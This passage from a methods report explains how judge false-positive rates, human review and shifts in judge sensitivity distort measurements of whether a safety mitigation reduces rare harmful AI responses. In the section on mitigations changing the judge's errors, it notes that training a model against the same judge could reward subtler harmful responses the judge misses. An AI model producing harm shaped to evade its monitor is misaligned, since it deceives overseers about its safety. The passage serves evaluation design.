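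*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses the same argument to compare rates of state-aligned answers. Its judge missed many such answers, but its false-positive rate was at most 1.5% in a check against human labels. The paper treats false positives as negligible, which is reasonable when the measured rate of state-aligned answers is about 11%. In the invented population, the same false-positive rate would produce about 21 false alarms for every real harm, so the argument would apply only after people had reviewed the flags.

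The reviewers have to reject nearly all of the false alarms, though not every one. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of them, about 100 false harms per million conversations would remain alongside the 628 real ones, which would make the test somewhat less precise. If they wrongly confirmed 10%, the false harms would outnumber the real ones.

### When the mitigation changes the judge's errors

A mitigation that changes the wording of responses can also change the judge's false-positive rate, and when harm is rare, even a tiny change in that rate can hide or exaggerate the mitigation's effect. A rise from 1% to 1.02% would cancel the measured benefit. If the rate fell to 0.9%, the tester would measure a drop of about 1,180 harms per million, although the true reduction is 200.

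Reviewing the flagged cases largely solves this problem, because accurate reviewers reject the false alarms in both arms. But review can't correct for a mitigation that changes the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a retrained model is just as harmful as the old one, but its harmful responses are subtler, so the judge catches 80% of them instead of 90%. Reviewers would confirm 628 harms per million with the old model and 558 with the new one, and a useless mitigation would appear to cut harm by 11%. The risk is probably greatest when the developer used the same judge to train the new model, because the training could reward harmful responses that the judge misses.

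Checking unflagged conversations at random is a slow way to detect a fall in the judge's sensitivity. With the mitigation off and a sensitivity of 90%, people would have to read about 14,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed harm. It is more efficient to collect harmful responses from each arm without using the judge, then count how many the judge catches. About 200 from each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Finding them by reading high-risk conversations would take about 4,000 conversations with the mitigation off and 6,700 with it on, or roughly 890 hours of reading in total. The result would apply to the kinds of harm found in those conversations, and the judge might still miss other kinds elsewhere.
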